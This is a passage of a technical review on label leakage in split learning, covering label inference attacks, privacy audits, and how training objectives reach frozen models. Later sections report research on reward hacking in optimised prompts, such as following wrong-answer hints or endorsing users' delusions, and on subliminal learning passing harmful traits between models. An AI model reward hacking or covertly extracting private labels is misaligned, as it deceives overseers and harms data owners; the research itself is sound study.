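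A participant can increase what its encoder learns. In split learning each party runs its own optimiser, so the platform can raise its encoder's learning rate without telling the advertiser. In the two-weight network, a fourfold increase shifted more of the change to the encoder's weight. Fu and colleagues tested a subtler version that multiplies each encoder weight's update by up to five when successive updates point in the same direction. Completion accuracy on CINIC-10 rose by about six points on both training and test images. On CIFAR-10 it rose from 80.2% to 84.8% on training images but only from 63.0% to 63.4% on test images, so there the encoder seems to have learned mainly about the training examples. The joint model's own accuracy changed by less than two points on every dataset, which would make the manipulation hard to notice.

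They attribute the gain to competition between the participants' encoders, in which the head comes to depend more on whichever encoder improves fastest. This also fits their finding that the attack weakens as more participants share the features. With the faster optimiser, the attack's F1 score on breast tissue stayed above 0.70 with up to eight participants but fell to 0.64 with ten. Adding participants gave each encoder fewer images as well as less influence on the head, and the experiment does not separate the two effects.

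### Fine-tuning a pretrained model

A random encoder also lacks any general ability to process images or text. A pretrained language model is a better starting point because it can process text before it receives any gradient from the new task.

*Label Privacy in Split Learning for Large Models with Parameter-Efficient Training* (Zmushko, Mansurov and colleagues, 2024) studies companies that fine-tune a model on someone else's server. The server runs the pretrained model, which acts as the encoder, while the client keeps the labels and a small head. Training changes only the head and the LoRA adapters, which each add the product of two thin matrices to one of the model's large weight matrices. The adapters have less than 0.1% as many weights as the model.

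They compared this with a version that has no adapters, in which the client trains a head on the frozen model's outputs. The tasks were SST-2, which asks whether a film review is positive; QNLI, which asks whether a sentence answers a question; and MNLI, which asks whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. For each run they report the model's accuracy and a "leak" score, both as percentages:

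| Model | Task | Accuracy, frozen | Accuracy, fine-tuned | Leak, frozen | Leak, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa-XXLarge | SST-2 | 82.9 | 96.9 | 53.9 | 99.1 |
| DeBERTa-XXLarge | QNLI | 72.6 | 96.0 | 51.5 | 99.1 |
| DeBERTa-XXLarge | MNLI | 49.2 | 91.9 | 34.2 | 91.5 |
| Flan-T5-Large | SST-2 | 92.8 | 96.1 | 55.8 | 98.3 |
| Flan-T5-Large | QNLI | 83.2 | 95.3 | 58.7 | 98.9 |
| Flan-T5-Large | MNLI | 73.9 | 90.5 | 34.6 | 85.9 |
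| LLaMA-2 7B | SST-2 | 94.6 | 97.4 | 59.1 | 99.3 |
| LLaMA-2 7B | QNLI | 77.0 | 95.0 | 53.3 | 85.5 |

The leak score is the highest score that any of three attacks reached at any point in training. One ranks examples by the length of the encoder's output, one looks for a split along the directions in which the outputs vary most, and one uses k-means, an algorithm that sorts the outputs into groups of nearby points. None needs labelled examples. Guessing would score about 50 on the two-class tasks and 33 on MNLI. Taking the highest of many measurements inflates the score a little, which may explain part of the frozen models' 51 to 59 but cannot explain a rise to 99.

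For LLaMA-2 on film reviews, fine-tuning raised accuracy by less than 3 points but raised the leak score by 40. The frozen model's outputs already contained nearly everything a head needed to tell positive reviews from negative ones, but an attacker without labels could not find it.

An example shows how both can be true. Suppose the encoder represents each review by two numbers. The first is −10 or 10, depending on the film's genre, and the second is −1 or 1, depending on the reviewer's opinion. A head trained with labels can ignore the first number and classify every review correctly. K-means finds the two most widely separated groups, which are the genres, and gets only half the opinions right. If fine-tuning stretches the second number to −30 or 30, k-means groups the reviews by opinion and gets them all right, while the head's accuracy stays at 100%.

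The update formula explains the stretching, because each step moves the outputs for positive examples one way along the head's vector and those for negative examples the other way. These updates continue as long as p differs from y, even for reviews that the model already classifies correctly. Zmushko and colleagues plotted DeBERTa's outputs at several stages of training and saw the two classes start out mixed and gradually separate into clusters. An attacker who sees the clusters only needs to learn which is which.

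On the film reviews, fine-tuning therefore took a label that a trained head could already decode and made it dominate the encoder's output. For DeBERTa on MNLI, fine-tuning also made the label much easier to decode, and accuracy rose from 49.2% to 91.9%. The leak score does not simply follow accuracy. On QNLI, fine-tuned LLaMA-2 was nearly as accurate as DeBERTa but had a leak score almost 14 points lower.

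A small number of new weights can have a large effect. In the linear model with a fixed head, the total change to the encoder is v uᵀ, which two vectors fully describe. For a 1,000 × 1,000 matrix, that is 2,000 numbers instead of a million. LoRA adapters store changes of this kind, and the ones for DeBERTa had room for eight such pairs of vectors per matrix. A label with two or three classes does not need many directions, so the adapters' small size gives little protection. Zmushko and colleagues also propose a defence that uses several sets of adapters at once.

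### Recovering labels without labelled examples

The leak scores show that an attacker can sometimes group examples correctly without knowing any labels. In *LEA*, Jiang, Fu and colleagues (2026) also try to name the groups. Their label enumeration attack starts from the participant's own inputs, not from its trained encoder. The participant sorts its records into as many clusters as there are classes, then tries every way of assigning class names to the clusters.

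For each assignment, the participant copies its initial encoder, adds a substitute head and calculates the gradient that the assumed labels would produce in the first round of training. It keeps the assignment whose gradient is closest in direction to the real one and trains the corresponding copy to predict labels. In a two-class task, early predictions are close to 0.5, so swapping the labels almost reverses the gradient. In one test on breast-cancer records, the cosine similarity with the real gradient was 0.87 for the correct assignment and −0.70 for the wrong one.

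Ten classes can be assigned to ten clusters in 3,628,800 ways. Jiang and colleagues avoid testing them all by labeling two clusters at a time, which took only 190 simulated models and about 82 minutes on a desktop computer. With a trained head, the attack was 92.9% accurate on two-party breast-cancer data, 98.3% on three handwritten digits and 82.8% on all ten. It also reached 94.0% on a set of loan records, but always predicting "no default" would be right about 91% of the time, because non-defaulters outnumber defaulters about ten to one.

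The attack depends on Jiang and colleagues' assumption that the real head's weights all start out positive. They make the substitute's weights positive too, because early gradients hardly distinguish swapped labels from a reversed head. Common methods draw starting weights at random from both signs, so the attack's results may not carry over to heads initialized that way.

Comparing the encoders' final weights instead of their first gradients picked the wrong assignment in one breast-cancer test. The wrong encoder's weights had a similarity of 0.95 with the real ones, against 0.71 for the right encoder. In the two-weight network, the weights (2, 2) and (−2, −2) are opposite but give identical predictions. Comparing weights directly is therefore a poor way to find out what an encoder has learned, especially without the head it trained with.

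The attack's accuracy is weaker evidence about the trained encoder than it might seem, because most of the attack's information about the labels comes from the inputs. The gradient supplies about 22 bits, enough to choose one of the 3,628,800 assignments of clusters to digits. The labels of MNIST's 60,000 training images amount to roughly 200,000 bits, and the clusters have to supply the rest. In the ten-digit test, the finished attack model was 82.8% accurate, compared with 88.7% for the clustering it started from.

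## Separating what training added from what the input already showed

An attacker who recovers a label from an encoder's output may be using something the encoder learned from the labels, or only information that was already in the input. A picture of a handwritten 7, for example, shows its label without any training. Many label-recovery experiments use pictures or sentences that a person could label at a glance, so a high score is weak evidence that joint training put label information into the encoder.

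Label differential privacy guarantees that changing one person's label changes the probability of any training outcome by a factor of at most e^ε. At ε = 0.1 the factor is about 1.1, so the trained model can depend only very slightly on any one label. In *Does Label Differential Privacy Prevent Label Inference Attacks?* (Wu, Zhou and colleagues, 2022), one CIFAR-10 model with this guarantee still gave the correct label for 86.9% of its training images. It did just as well on new images (87.6%), whose labels it cannot have memorised. Wu and colleagues conclude that any model that generalises well will let an attacker infer its training labels, and that only the gain over the best prediction from the inputs should count as leakage.

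### Counting only the gain

Busa-Fekete, Muñoz Medina and colleagues (2024), in *Auditing Privacy Mechanisms via Label Inference Attacks*, call this gain the reconstruction advantage. Imagine two attackers who both have every user's viewing record and both know how often each kind of record leads to a purchase. One of them also sees something that depends on the labels, such as a noisy copy of them. If both guess as well as possible, then

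advantage = accuracy with the extra information − accuracy without it

Suppose the advertiser publishes its purchase labels after flipping each one with probability 0.25. One user's viewing record implies a 40% chance of a purchase. Without the published label, the best guess is "no purchase", which is right 60% of the time. With it, the best guess is whatever the label says, which is right 75% of the time, so the advantage is 15 percentage points.

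For another user, the record implies only a 10% chance of a purchase. A published label of "bought" raises the chance to 25%, so "no purchase" is still the better guess. The advantage is therefore zero, although the attacker has learned something. For this reason, Busa-Fekete and colleagues also compare the odds before and after the attacker sees the label. The "bought" label triples the odds of a purchase for both users, from 2:3 to 2:1 for the first and from 1:9 to 1:3 for the second.

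If η is the chance of a purchase given the record and π is the chance of a flip, the advantage is min(η, 1 − η) − π, or zero if that is negative, so it depends heavily on the data. Wu and colleagues proved that label differential privacy limits the advantage to 1 − 2/(1 + e^ε), which is 0.46 at ε = 1. Flipping labels at that privacy level gives at most half of this. On one dataset that Busa-Fekete and colleagues tested, the advantage was only 0.00095.

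Raw accuracy can be especially misleading when one label is rare. About 97% of the records in Wu and colleagues' sample of Criteo advertising data were non-clicks, so an attack that answered "no click" for nearly every record was right about 97% of the time. When they weighted correct guesses so that the two classes counted equally, such an attack scored 50%. The best model they trained scored 67.6% on test data, and the attack scored lower than that at ε = 2 or below, so its advantage was negative. This means only that the attack was poor, because the ideal attacker in the definition could ignore the extra information and do no worse than before.

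The definition assumes that both attackers know the labelling rule. For a user outside the training set, the encoder's output adds nothing to the viewing record and the rule, so the reconstruction advantage is zero however much the encoder has learned. Reconstruction advantage therefore measures memorised labels. A real platform does not know the rule, and a trained encoder may be its best way to learn it. Measuring the learned rule requires a comparison with an attacker who has the same inputs and the same few labelled examples but no trained encoder. Fu and colleagues made this kind of comparison when they used an untrained encoder as a control.

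The baseline is also hard to calculate, because nobody knows the true chance of a purchase for each record. Busa-Fekete and colleagues estimate it by training a classifier. *Observational Auditing of Label Privacy* (Kalemaj, Melis and colleagues, 2026) instead sets up a game in which the baseline is always 50%. After normal training, a tester flips a coin for each training example. The attacker sees the example with its real label if the coin lands heads, or with a label drawn from the predictions of a second model, trained on different data, if it lands tails. The attacker must then say whether the label is the real one.

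If the second model imitates real labels well, the attacker can do better than chance only by using what the first model memorised. The attack compares the probabilities that the two models assign to the label shown. Suppose a user is shown as a buyer, and the first model assigns this label a probability of 0.9 but the second only 0.3. The gap suggests that the label is real and that the first model trained on it. The attacker gives more weight to labels to which the second model assigns a low probability, because a substitute label that happens to match the real one cannot be detected. The attacker can also decline to guess when the evidence is weak.

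Kalemaj and colleagues convert the attacker's success into a lower bound on ε. For CIFAR-10 classifiers trained without privacy protection, the bounds were between 2.1 and 2.5, so the classifiers had clearly stored some individual labels. A guarantee of ε = 2.5 would still let an attacker be right about 92% of the time. On Criteo the bounds were 1.3 to 1.6, and they fell to 0.06 for models trained with a guarantee of ε = 0.1.

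The test leaves the training data unchanged, and a company that retrains its model every day can use yesterday's version as the second model. If the second model is poor, though, its labels are easy to spot and the test overstates the leakage. The attack also needs class probabilities, so a tester would have to add a head to apply it to an encoder alone.

### Does label information increase with depth?

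In their 2024 survey, *Label Leakage in Vertical Federated Learning*, Liu, Lou and colleagues described a trained encoder's outputs as strongly correlated with the labels. Clustering attacks and model completion both rely on that correlation. In March 2026, Liu, Xu and colleagues (with the same first author) argued that the attacks' success was largely an illusion.

Liu, Xu and colleagues trained a different kind of encoder on each of five image datasets: handwritten digits (MNIST), two sets of everyday photographs (CIFAR-10 and CINIC-10), street photographs of house numbers (SVHN) and 43 kinds of German traffic sign (GTSRB). They divided each image's features among up to 16 encoders, which all fed one head, and estimated the mutual information between each layer's output and the label. The highest value in the head was 13 to 307 times the highest in the encoder, and the ratio grew with the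 number of encoders. They concluded that the labels had little influence on the encoders.

These ratios cannot all be ratios of true mutual information. With only one encoder, the head receives only that encoder's output, so it cannot contain more information about a new image's label than the output does. In the paper's attack on a single MNIST encoder, clustering the outputs recovered 85.5% of the labels. By Fano's inequality, which gives the minimum information needed for a given accuracy, the outputs must have contained at least 2.3 of the 3.3 bits that identify a digit. The head cannot contain more than 3.3 bits, so the true ratio in that network was below 1.5.

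The estimator is probably the cause. Liu, Xu and colleagues used a method developed for choosing variables in spectrometry, and *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* describes mutual information as notoriously difficult to estimate when the data have many dimensions. Such an estimator may easily detect information in the later layers, where examples of a class lie close together, but miss most of it in earlier ones.

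Their proof that label information must increase with depth puts the label last in the chain X → T₁ → … → Tₙ → S₁ → … → Sₘ → Y, where T stands for the encoder's layers and S for the head's. For the first layer's output T, the chain rule for mutual information allows two ways of writing the same quantity:

I(T; Y) + I(X; Y | T) = I(X; Y) + I(T; Y | X)

In their chain, X affects Y only through T, so the second term on the left is zero. This leaves

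I(T; Y) = I(X; Y) + I(T; Y | X)

The last term, I(T; Y | X), cannot be negative, so they conclude that T has at least as much label information as X. But once training has fixed the weights, T is a function of X, so it adds no information about Y to someone who already knows X. The term is therefore zero, and the equation becomes I(T; Y) = I(X; Y). The same holds for each later layer, so their equation implies that label information stays constant throughout one party's encoder.

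Even that is too generous, because it assumes that no layer loses anything. Without the assumption, the result is

I(T; Y) = I(X; Y) − I(X; Y | T)

A layer that output only an image's average brightness, for instance, would lose nearly everything about which digit it showed.

The mistake comes from putting the true label at the end of the chain, where the network's prediction belongs. *A Critical Review of Information Bottleneck Theory* (2021) puts the label at the start, linked to the layers only through the input, and the prediction at the end. Liu, Xu and colleagues cite *Deep Learning and the Information Bottleneck Principle* (2015) as an inspiration, but that paper contradicts their conclusion by saying that later layers cannot recover label information that an earlier layer has lost.

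Combining the outputs of several encoders can produce a real increase in information. Suppose a platform knows whether a user is interested in bicycles, and a bank knows whether the user can afford one. Each fact is true of half the users, the two are independent, and a user buys only if both are true. Either fact alone provides 0.31 bits of information about the purchase, and together they provide 0.81 bits.

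With several encoders, the estimates jumped at the cut on three of the five datasets, and some of that jump may be real. Liu, Xu and colleagues also found that each encoder's label information fell as they added more encoders. They attribute this to "model compensation", in which the head takes over work that the encoders no longer do. At least part of the fall has a simpler cause, which is that with 14 encoders, each one receives about 56 of an MNIST image's 784 pixels, and these show much less of the digit even before training.

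### Usable information

Usable information, which does tend to increase with depth, has a similar formula. For a family of predictors V, it is

I_V(Z → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | Z)

H_V(Y | Z) is the lowest average loss that any predictor in the family can achieve when given Z, where the loss is −log of the probability assigned to the correct label. H_V(Y) is the lowest average loss achievable without Z. If the family includes every possible predictor, the difference H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | Z) is the ordinary mutual information between Z and Y.

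Suppose users buy a bicycle only if they have visited exactly one of two pages, and all four combinations of visits are equally common. Which pages a user visited determines whether they buy, so the visits and the purchase have one bit of mutual information. A linear classifier given the visits can do no better than assign every user a probability of 0.5, so the information usable by that classifier is zero. If an encoder outputs 1 for users who visited exactly one page and 0 for the rest, a linear classifier can predict every purchase from that output. The encoder has raised the usable information to one bit without changing the mutual information.

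The labels can cause much of this increase. In *Understanding Deep Neural Networks via Linear Separability of Hidden Layers* (2023), a method that pretrained each layer without labels did not make the classes easier to separate with a linear boundary, but fine-tuning with labels quickly did.

Even if the head has far more usable information than the encoder, most of what the encoder has may still come from training on the labels. A large gap between the two is therefore not evidence that the labels had little influence on the encoder.

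### Training on different labels

To test how much the encoders had learned from labels, Liu, Xu and colleagues gave each dataset three new sets of labels, with progressively fewer classes. One set for CIFAR-10 merged its ten classes into five, such as "pet" for cats and dogs, and one for MNIST divided the digits into odd and even. They trained new single-encoder networks on these labels, checked that the full model was about as accurate as before, and repeated the clustering and model completion attacks.

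Guessing is easier with fewer classes, so Liu, Xu and colleagues adjusted the accuracy of each attack by dividing it by the chance level of the new task and multiplying it by the chance level of the original one. For odd and even digits, that means dividing by 50% and multiplying by 10%, so a perfect attack would score 20%. On MNIST, the reported accuracy of clustering dropped from 85.54% for digits to 17.00% for odd and even, and that of model completion dropped from 93.90% to 18.66%.

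Undoing the calculation gives raw accuracies of 85.0% and 93.3%, which are almost the same as for the original digits. Raw accuracy flatters the two-class task, so a fairer measure is the share of the possible improvement over chance, (accuracy − chance) / (1 − chance). This is 0 for guessing and 1 for a perfect attack, whatever the number of classes. For the two new tasks whose classes are described above, it gives:

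| Dataset and attack | Labels | Reported score (%) | Raw accuracy (%) | Share of possible improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, clustering | 10 digits | 85.5 | 85.5 | 0.84 |
| MNIST, clustering | odd or even | 17.0 | 85.0 | 0.70 |
| MNIST, completion | 10 digits | 93.9 | 93.9 | 0.93 |
| MNIST, completion | odd or even | 18.7 | 93.3 | 0.87 |
| CIFAR-10, clustering | 10 classes | 18.7 | 18.7 | 0.10 |
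| CIFAR-10, clustering | 5 classes | 17.3 | 34.6 | 0.18 |
| CIFAR-10, completion | 10 classes | 29.6 | 29.6 | 0.22 |
| CIFAR-10, completion | 5 classes | 23.5 | 47.0 | 0.34 |

The decline on MNIST is modest, and on CIFAR-10 both attacks improved.

Liu, Xu and colleagues also found that the mutual information between images and labels fell along with the attack scores, and took this as evidence that the attacks depend on a natural match between the two. But the information had to fall somewhat even if every image showed its label perfectly, because ten equally common classes have 3.3 bits of entropy and two have only one. The highest possible attack score drops from 100% to 20% for the same reason.

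The MNIST result may be evidence against their conclusion. Nothing about the shapes of 3, 5 and 7 sets them apart as a group from 4, 6 and 8, so an encoder that had learned only the visual structure of the images would be unlikely to produce separate clusters for odd and even digits. But clustering was 85% accurate, which suggests that training on the new labels had rearranged the encoder's outputs. Running the same attack on an untrained encoder would show whether training was responsible.

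Recovering the odd and even labels from an encoder doesn't show what else it has learned. *NeuCEPT* (2022) compared two networks trained on this task. Linear probes for odd and even gave nearly identical results on both networks, but probes for the original digits gave clearly different results.

On other datasets the decline was real. On house numbers, random guessing would score 10% with any new set of labels. The clustering attack fell from 20.5% to 9.6% with the fewest classes, although the full model was still about 90% accurate. Clustering also fell almost to chance on both sets of photographs, where it was already weak. Model completion held up better, scoring 14.5% on house numbers. On traffic signs, the lowest scores were 4.4% for clustering and 7.3% for completion. Liu, Xu and colleagues say the attacks fell below random guessing on some datasets, including traffic signs, but both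 scores are above the 2.3% expected from guessing among the 43 original classes.

The scores for the original labels match, or nearly match, those the paper reports elsewhere for the earliest cut tested, so the new labels seem to have been tested only on the shortest encoders. For those encoders, the house-number result is good evidence that a network can learn a label without the encoder's outputs forming clusters that match it.

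### Moving the cut

In a separate experiment with the original labels, Liu, Xu and colleagues kept the total number of layers fixed and moved the cut from the second-last layer to the fifth-last. The encoder lost three layers and the head gained them. Accuracies are percentages:

| Dataset | Clustering, latest cut | Clustering, earliest cut | Completion, latest cut | Completion, earliest cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
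| MNIST | 94.7 | 85.5 | 96.5 | 93.9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 37.9 | 18.7 | 43.2 | 29.2 |
| CINIC-10 | 44.3 | 13.8 | 52.8 | 26.5 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 73.0 | 20.5 | 83.9 | 64.5 |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 55.5 | 36.3 | 79.8 | 64.7 |

Moving the cut changed the full model's accuracy by less than three points, so the label owner lost little accuracy. On house numbers, clustering fell from 72.96% to 20.50%, while model completion fell only from 83.94% to 64.53%. Only clustering on the two sets of photographs fell close to the level of random guessing, although Liu, Xu and colleagues say that an earlier cut reduces the attacks to that level. On traffic signs, clustering was still about 16 times better than chance at the earliest cut.

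The difference between the attacks makes sense in terms of usable information. K-means works only if the label dominates the encoder's output, while model completion can use label information in a less convenient form. An earlier cut mostly makes the label harder to extract.

It is less clear how much of the fall is due to training contributing less. A shorter encoder does less processing whether or not it is trained, so separating the two effects would require comparison with an untrained encoder at each cut. Liu, Xu and colleagues also warn that an earlier cut keeps the encoder's output closer to the raw input, which may help the label owner reconstruct the other party's images.

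### Random labels

A more direct definition of what training adds comes from Harutyunyan, Reing and colleagues (2020), in *Improving Generalization by Controlling Label-Noise Information in Neural Network Weights*. They study how much a network's weights reveal about all its training labels to someone who already has all the training inputs. For the encoder in a split model, the quantity is

I(encoder weights; training labels | training inputs)

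The labels reach the encoder's weights only through the cut-layer gradients, so training cannot add more label information to the encoder than those gradients contain. Harutyunyan and colleagues make the same point about ordinary networks, where backpropagation below the last layer does not use the labels, so the gradients further down contain no more label information than the last layer's gradient. The encoder may keep far less than this limit, because a sequence of gradients can identify nearly every label, while the weights may retain only a general rule.

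The result also depends on what the observer knows in advance. An observer who can read digits already knows every MNIST label from the images, so the encoder provides no information about the labels, whatever it has learned. If the observer knows only that the labels separate either odd digits from even or small digits from large, with both rules equally likely, then an encoder that has clearly learned odd and even provides one bit in total for all 60,000 images.

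Random labels remove this ambiguity. If a fair coin decides every label, no rule can predict the labels from the inputs, so any information about them in the encoder must have come from training. Suppose the advertiser trains with coin-flip labels for 100,000 users, and someone later recovers 90% of them from the encoder and the viewing records. By Fano's inequality, the encoder's weights must contain at least 0.53 bits of label information per user, or about 53,000 bits in total.

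Harutyunyan and colleagues ran a similar test on MNIST after changing 80% of the training labels to random wrong digits. A network whose weights hold no information about these particular labels must fail to match at least 80% of them on average. One bit of label information per image lowers that minimum to 40.5%. Standard networks soon matched more than 20% of the training labels, even with common techniques for discouraging memorisation, so they must have memorised some. Another algorithm limited label information with the help of a second network that predicted gradients without using labels. It stayed at 20% and did well on images with correct labels. These figures are for whole networks, so they do not show how the memorised labels divide between early and late layers.

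Training on random labels also changes a network in ways unrelated to the labels. In *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?*, Maennel, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues (2020) trained a network on 20,000 CIFAR-10 images with random labels, scaled its weights back to their original size, and then trained it on 25,000 different images. It learned the second set faster than a new network did, whether the second set's labels were real or random. The rescaling rules out a change in the size of the weights as the cause. The first set's labels contained no information about the second set's, so the network must have learned something about images in general. Maennel and colleagues trace part of the benefit to the first layer, whose weights line up with the main ways in which small patches of the images vary.

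An untrained encoder is therefore an imperfect control, because some of a trained encoder's lead over it may come from this general adaptation to the inputs. Adding a third encoder, trained on the same inputs with random labels, would help. On new images, the random-label encoder's lead over the untrained one would reflect adaptation to the inputs, and the real-label encoder's lead over the random-label one would reflect the labelling rule. This second lead could overstate the rule's effect, because training on random labels sometimes slows later learning, as Maennel and colleagues found. The last layers become specialised for the random labels, and some of their units stop responding.

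Random labels also exaggerate memorisation, since a network with no rule to learn can reduce its loss only by memorising. The result shows how much an encoder can memorise, which may be far more than it does in normal training. Kalemaj and colleagues describe an earlier type of audit that avoids most of this problem by giving random binary labels only to examples added for the audit. The rest of the data keeps its real labels, so the network still has a rule to learn. An attacker with no leaked information would guess the random labels correctly half the time.

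## Frozen models, tools and models trained on another model's outputs

If a training run never updates a model's weights, those weights contain no more information about the run's objective or labels afterwards than before, because they are the same numbers. This holds however well the complete system learns its task.

A model is frozen only if everything stored in it stays fixed. Many image models contain batch normalisation layers, which keep running averages of the numbers that pass through them, and common software can keep updating those averages after a developer has frozen the weights. A search engine that logs its queries and retrains on them is not frozen either. The choice of model can also let in some information about the labels. If the advertiser tries eight pretrained models and keeps the one that best predicts purchases, that choice can carry at most three bits of information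 about the labels (log₂ 8 = 3), which is very little compared with 100,000 purchase labels.

A system built around a frozen model can still learn a new task, so the new information must be somewhere else.

### Gradients through a frozen model

Suppose a trainable encoder feeds a frozen model, and the loss depends on the frozen model's output. By the chain rule, the gradient that reaches the encoder is

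g_in = Jᵀ g_out

where g_out is the gradient at the frozen model's output and J is the matrix of slopes of that output with respect to the model's input. If the frozen model simply multiplies its input by 3, a gradient of −0.5 at its output becomes −1.5 at its input. The encoder therefore learns from the same kind of signal as the platform's encoder did.

Learned prompts are the simplest use of this. A language model converts each token, a word or piece of a word, into a vector. In *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning*, Lester, Al-Rfou and Constant (2021) put a few extra vectors in front of the text and trained only those. With the largest model they tested, this worked about as well as retraining all the weights. The trained vectors need not match real words, so a person usually cannot tell from them what the task is.

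Tsimpoukelli, Menick and colleagues (2021), in *Multimodal Few-Shot Learning with Frozen Language Models*, trained a whole vision encoder through a frozen language model. The encoder turned each image into a couple of vectors, which were fed to the language model as if they were words, and the language model then predicted the image's caption. Gradients from the caption loss passed back through every layer of the language model to the encoder. The finished system could answer simple questions about pictures, although training had never adjusted the language model for pictures.

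In *TextCraftor* (2024), the trained part is further from what the objective measures. An image generator has a text encoder that reads the user's request and a larger network that gradually turns noise into a picture. *TextCraftor* used reward models to score the finished pictures for qualities such as attractiveness, then passed gradients back through the frozen picture-making network to update the text encoder, which handles only text.

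Training an input that stays the same for every example can give a frozen network a new task. In *Adversarial Reprogramming of Neural Networks*, Elsayed, Goodfellow and Sohl-Dickstein (2018) made classifiers trained on photographs recognize handwritten digits. They put a small picture of a digit in the middle of a larger image and trained only the pixels around it, using the same frame for all digits. They assigned each digit to a photographic class, such as "tench" for 0 and "goldfish" for 1, and trained the frame so that the classifier would answer "tench" when given a 0. Accuracy on new digits was well above 90%. The method worked much less well on networks with random weights, which suggests that the frame used features the classifiers had learned from photographs.

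### Tools and retrievers

Gradients cannot pass through a tool that a model calls through text. The model picks each token of its query from a fixed list, so a tiny change in its weights usually leaves the query unchanged, and a search engine does not provide gradients anyway. Training can only teach the model which queries lead to good results, typically by reinforcement learning.

A retriever, the component that picks documents for a language model to read, can be trained without sending a gradient through the documents' text. *Atlas* (Izacard, Lewis and colleagues, 2022) and *REPLUG* (Shi, Min and colleagues, 2023) both do this. The retriever scores some documents, and a softmax converts each document's score into a probability p, so that the probabilities add up to 1. The language model then reads the documents one at a time, and the training program records how probable each one makes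 the correct answer. The program converts those figures into a target probability q for each document. In one of the Atlas losses, the gradient for a document's score is p − q.

Suppose two documents start with equal scores, so p is 0.5 for both. The language model gives the correct answer a probability of 0.8 after the first document and 0.2 after the second, so q is 0.8 and 0.2. The gradients, p − q, are −0.3 and 0.3, and training raises the first document's score. This gradient has the same form as p − y, with the language model's usefulness ratings, q, in place of the label, y. Computing q requires the correct answer, so the answer influences the retriever without being one of its inputs.

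Atlas trains its language model along with its search component. REPLUG leaves the language model frozen and needs only its output probabilities, so it can use a model on another company's server. Training therefore changes only the small search component, not the large model that writes the answers. The loss favours any document that makes the desired answer more likely, accurate or not, so a skewed objective would affect which documents the search component chooses.

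### Objectives written into prompts

A developer can also improve a frozen language model's performance by rewriting its natural-language instructions. *GEPA* (2025) describes a program that does this for any system with one or more language-model prompts. The program records the system's runs, including tool calls and their results. A language model then reads the records, diagnoses what went wrong and proposes a new prompt. *TextGrad* (2024) has a similar aim, but it passes written criticism of the final answer back through the earlier steps in place of gradients. Both methods can carry information about the objective past a tool that blocks gradients.

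In *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible*, Biddulph and Carroll (2026) used GEPA to optimize prompts for tasks with flawed rewards, then tested whether people could read the objective in the resulting prompts. In these tasks, a model could score well by reward hacking, which means exploiting a loophole instead of doing what the designers wanted. In one task, half the multiple-choice questions came with a hint at a wrong answer, and the model earned reward for following the hint. Another task rewarded the model for agreeing with users' delusions, but only if a user's past conversations showed an uncritical trust in AI.

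One language model, the executor, did the tasks with fixed weights. A second, the optimiser, received the executor's answers and their rewards and rewrote the executor's prompt. The executor never received the rewards, but its prompt could describe what earned them.

When a prompt made the executor hack often, it usually described the hack. Biddulph and Carroll compared this with the written reasoning of models trained by reinforcement learning on the same tasks, which mentioned the hack less consistently even when the models were using it. They then had a language model delete the offending instructions. Hacking fell and performance on the intended task improved, with no retraining. (They told the language model which hack to look for, so this was easier than finding an unknown one.)

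The comparison favours prompts in some ways, because Biddulph and Carroll deliberately chose hacks simple enough to carry out without written reasoning and, in most runs, explicitly asked the optimiser to look for hacks. They report that prompts were still easier to monitor without that request. A prompt can also hold only a limited amount, and in two of the three tasks no prompt earned as much reward as reinforcement learning did, although reinforcement learning needed 20 to 160 times as many runs of the executor.

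A prompt also doesn't need to mention anything the executor already does. In an early version of a word-puzzle task, the reward favoured answers without self-criticism, but the executor rarely criticised itself whatever its instructions were, so the optimised prompts didn't mention self-criticism. A prompt records roughly the difference between the model's default behaviour and the behaviour the reward favours, so a harmless-looking prompt is weak evidence of harmless behaviour. Biddulph and Carroll also found a few prompts that caused hacking indirectly. Gradient-based prompt searches can produce gibberish that is still effective.

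### Learning from unrelated outputs

An objective can also reach a model that had no part in the original training run. In distillation, a student model learns to imitate the outputs of a teacher model. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) told a language model that it loved owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They discarded any output that was not a plain list of numbers and trained a second copy of the original model on the rest. That copy then named owls as its favourite animal much more often, an effect they called subliminal learning. The effect also occurred when the training data was computer code or written reasoning, and it transmitted harmful traits as well as favourite animals.

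*Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (Li, Ying and colleagues, 2026) reports one such test. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a mid-sized open model, named the cat as its favourite animal 3.1% of the time before training and 91.1% of the time after training on numbers from a copy that favoured cats. A control trained on numbers from an ordinary copy did so 2.9% of the time, so training on numbers alone did not cause the increase.

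Cloud and colleagues also produced the effect in a small classifier of handwritten digits, which is much easier to analyse. The network had ten outputs for the digits and a few auxiliary outputs with no assigned meaning. The teacher trained on labelled digits with a loss that ignored the auxiliary outputs, but those outputs changed anyway because they depended on the same encoder. The student started from the teacher's original weights and learned to match only the teacher's auxiliary outputs on images of random noise. Although it never trained on digit images, labels or the teacher's digit outputs, it classified more than half of the test digits correctly.

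Their theorem explains why the first step helps. Suppose both networks start from the same weights and training moves the teacher's weights by a small amount d. Let J be the matrix of slopes of the auxiliary outputs with respect to the weights, for whatever input the student is using. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about J d. If the student takes one step of size η to reduce half the squared difference, its weights change by

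s = η Jᵀ J d

The overlap between this change and the teacher's is

s · d = η ‖J d‖²

A squared length cannot be negative, so the student does not move in the opposite direction to the teacher, whatever the input. If the teacher took a single small step to reduce its loss L, then d = −ε∇L, and the student's step changes L by about −(η/ε)‖J d‖². The student therefore gets slightly better at a task whose labels it never received, unless J d is zero. In that case, the teacher's training had no effect on the outputs that the student copies, and the student learns nothing, although Cloud and colleagues describe movement towards the teacher as inevitable in their summary of the theorem.

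Suppose the encoder multiplies its input by w, the digit output multiplies the result by 1, and the auxiliary output multiplies it by b. The teacher and student both start with w = 1 and b = 2. Training on labels raises the teacher's w to 1.1. For an input of 1, the teacher's auxiliary output is now 2.2 and the student's is 2. One training step of size 0.1 toward the teacher's auxiliary output raises the student's w by 0.1 × 0.2 × 2 = 0.04, so the student's digit output also rises, from 1 to 1.04.

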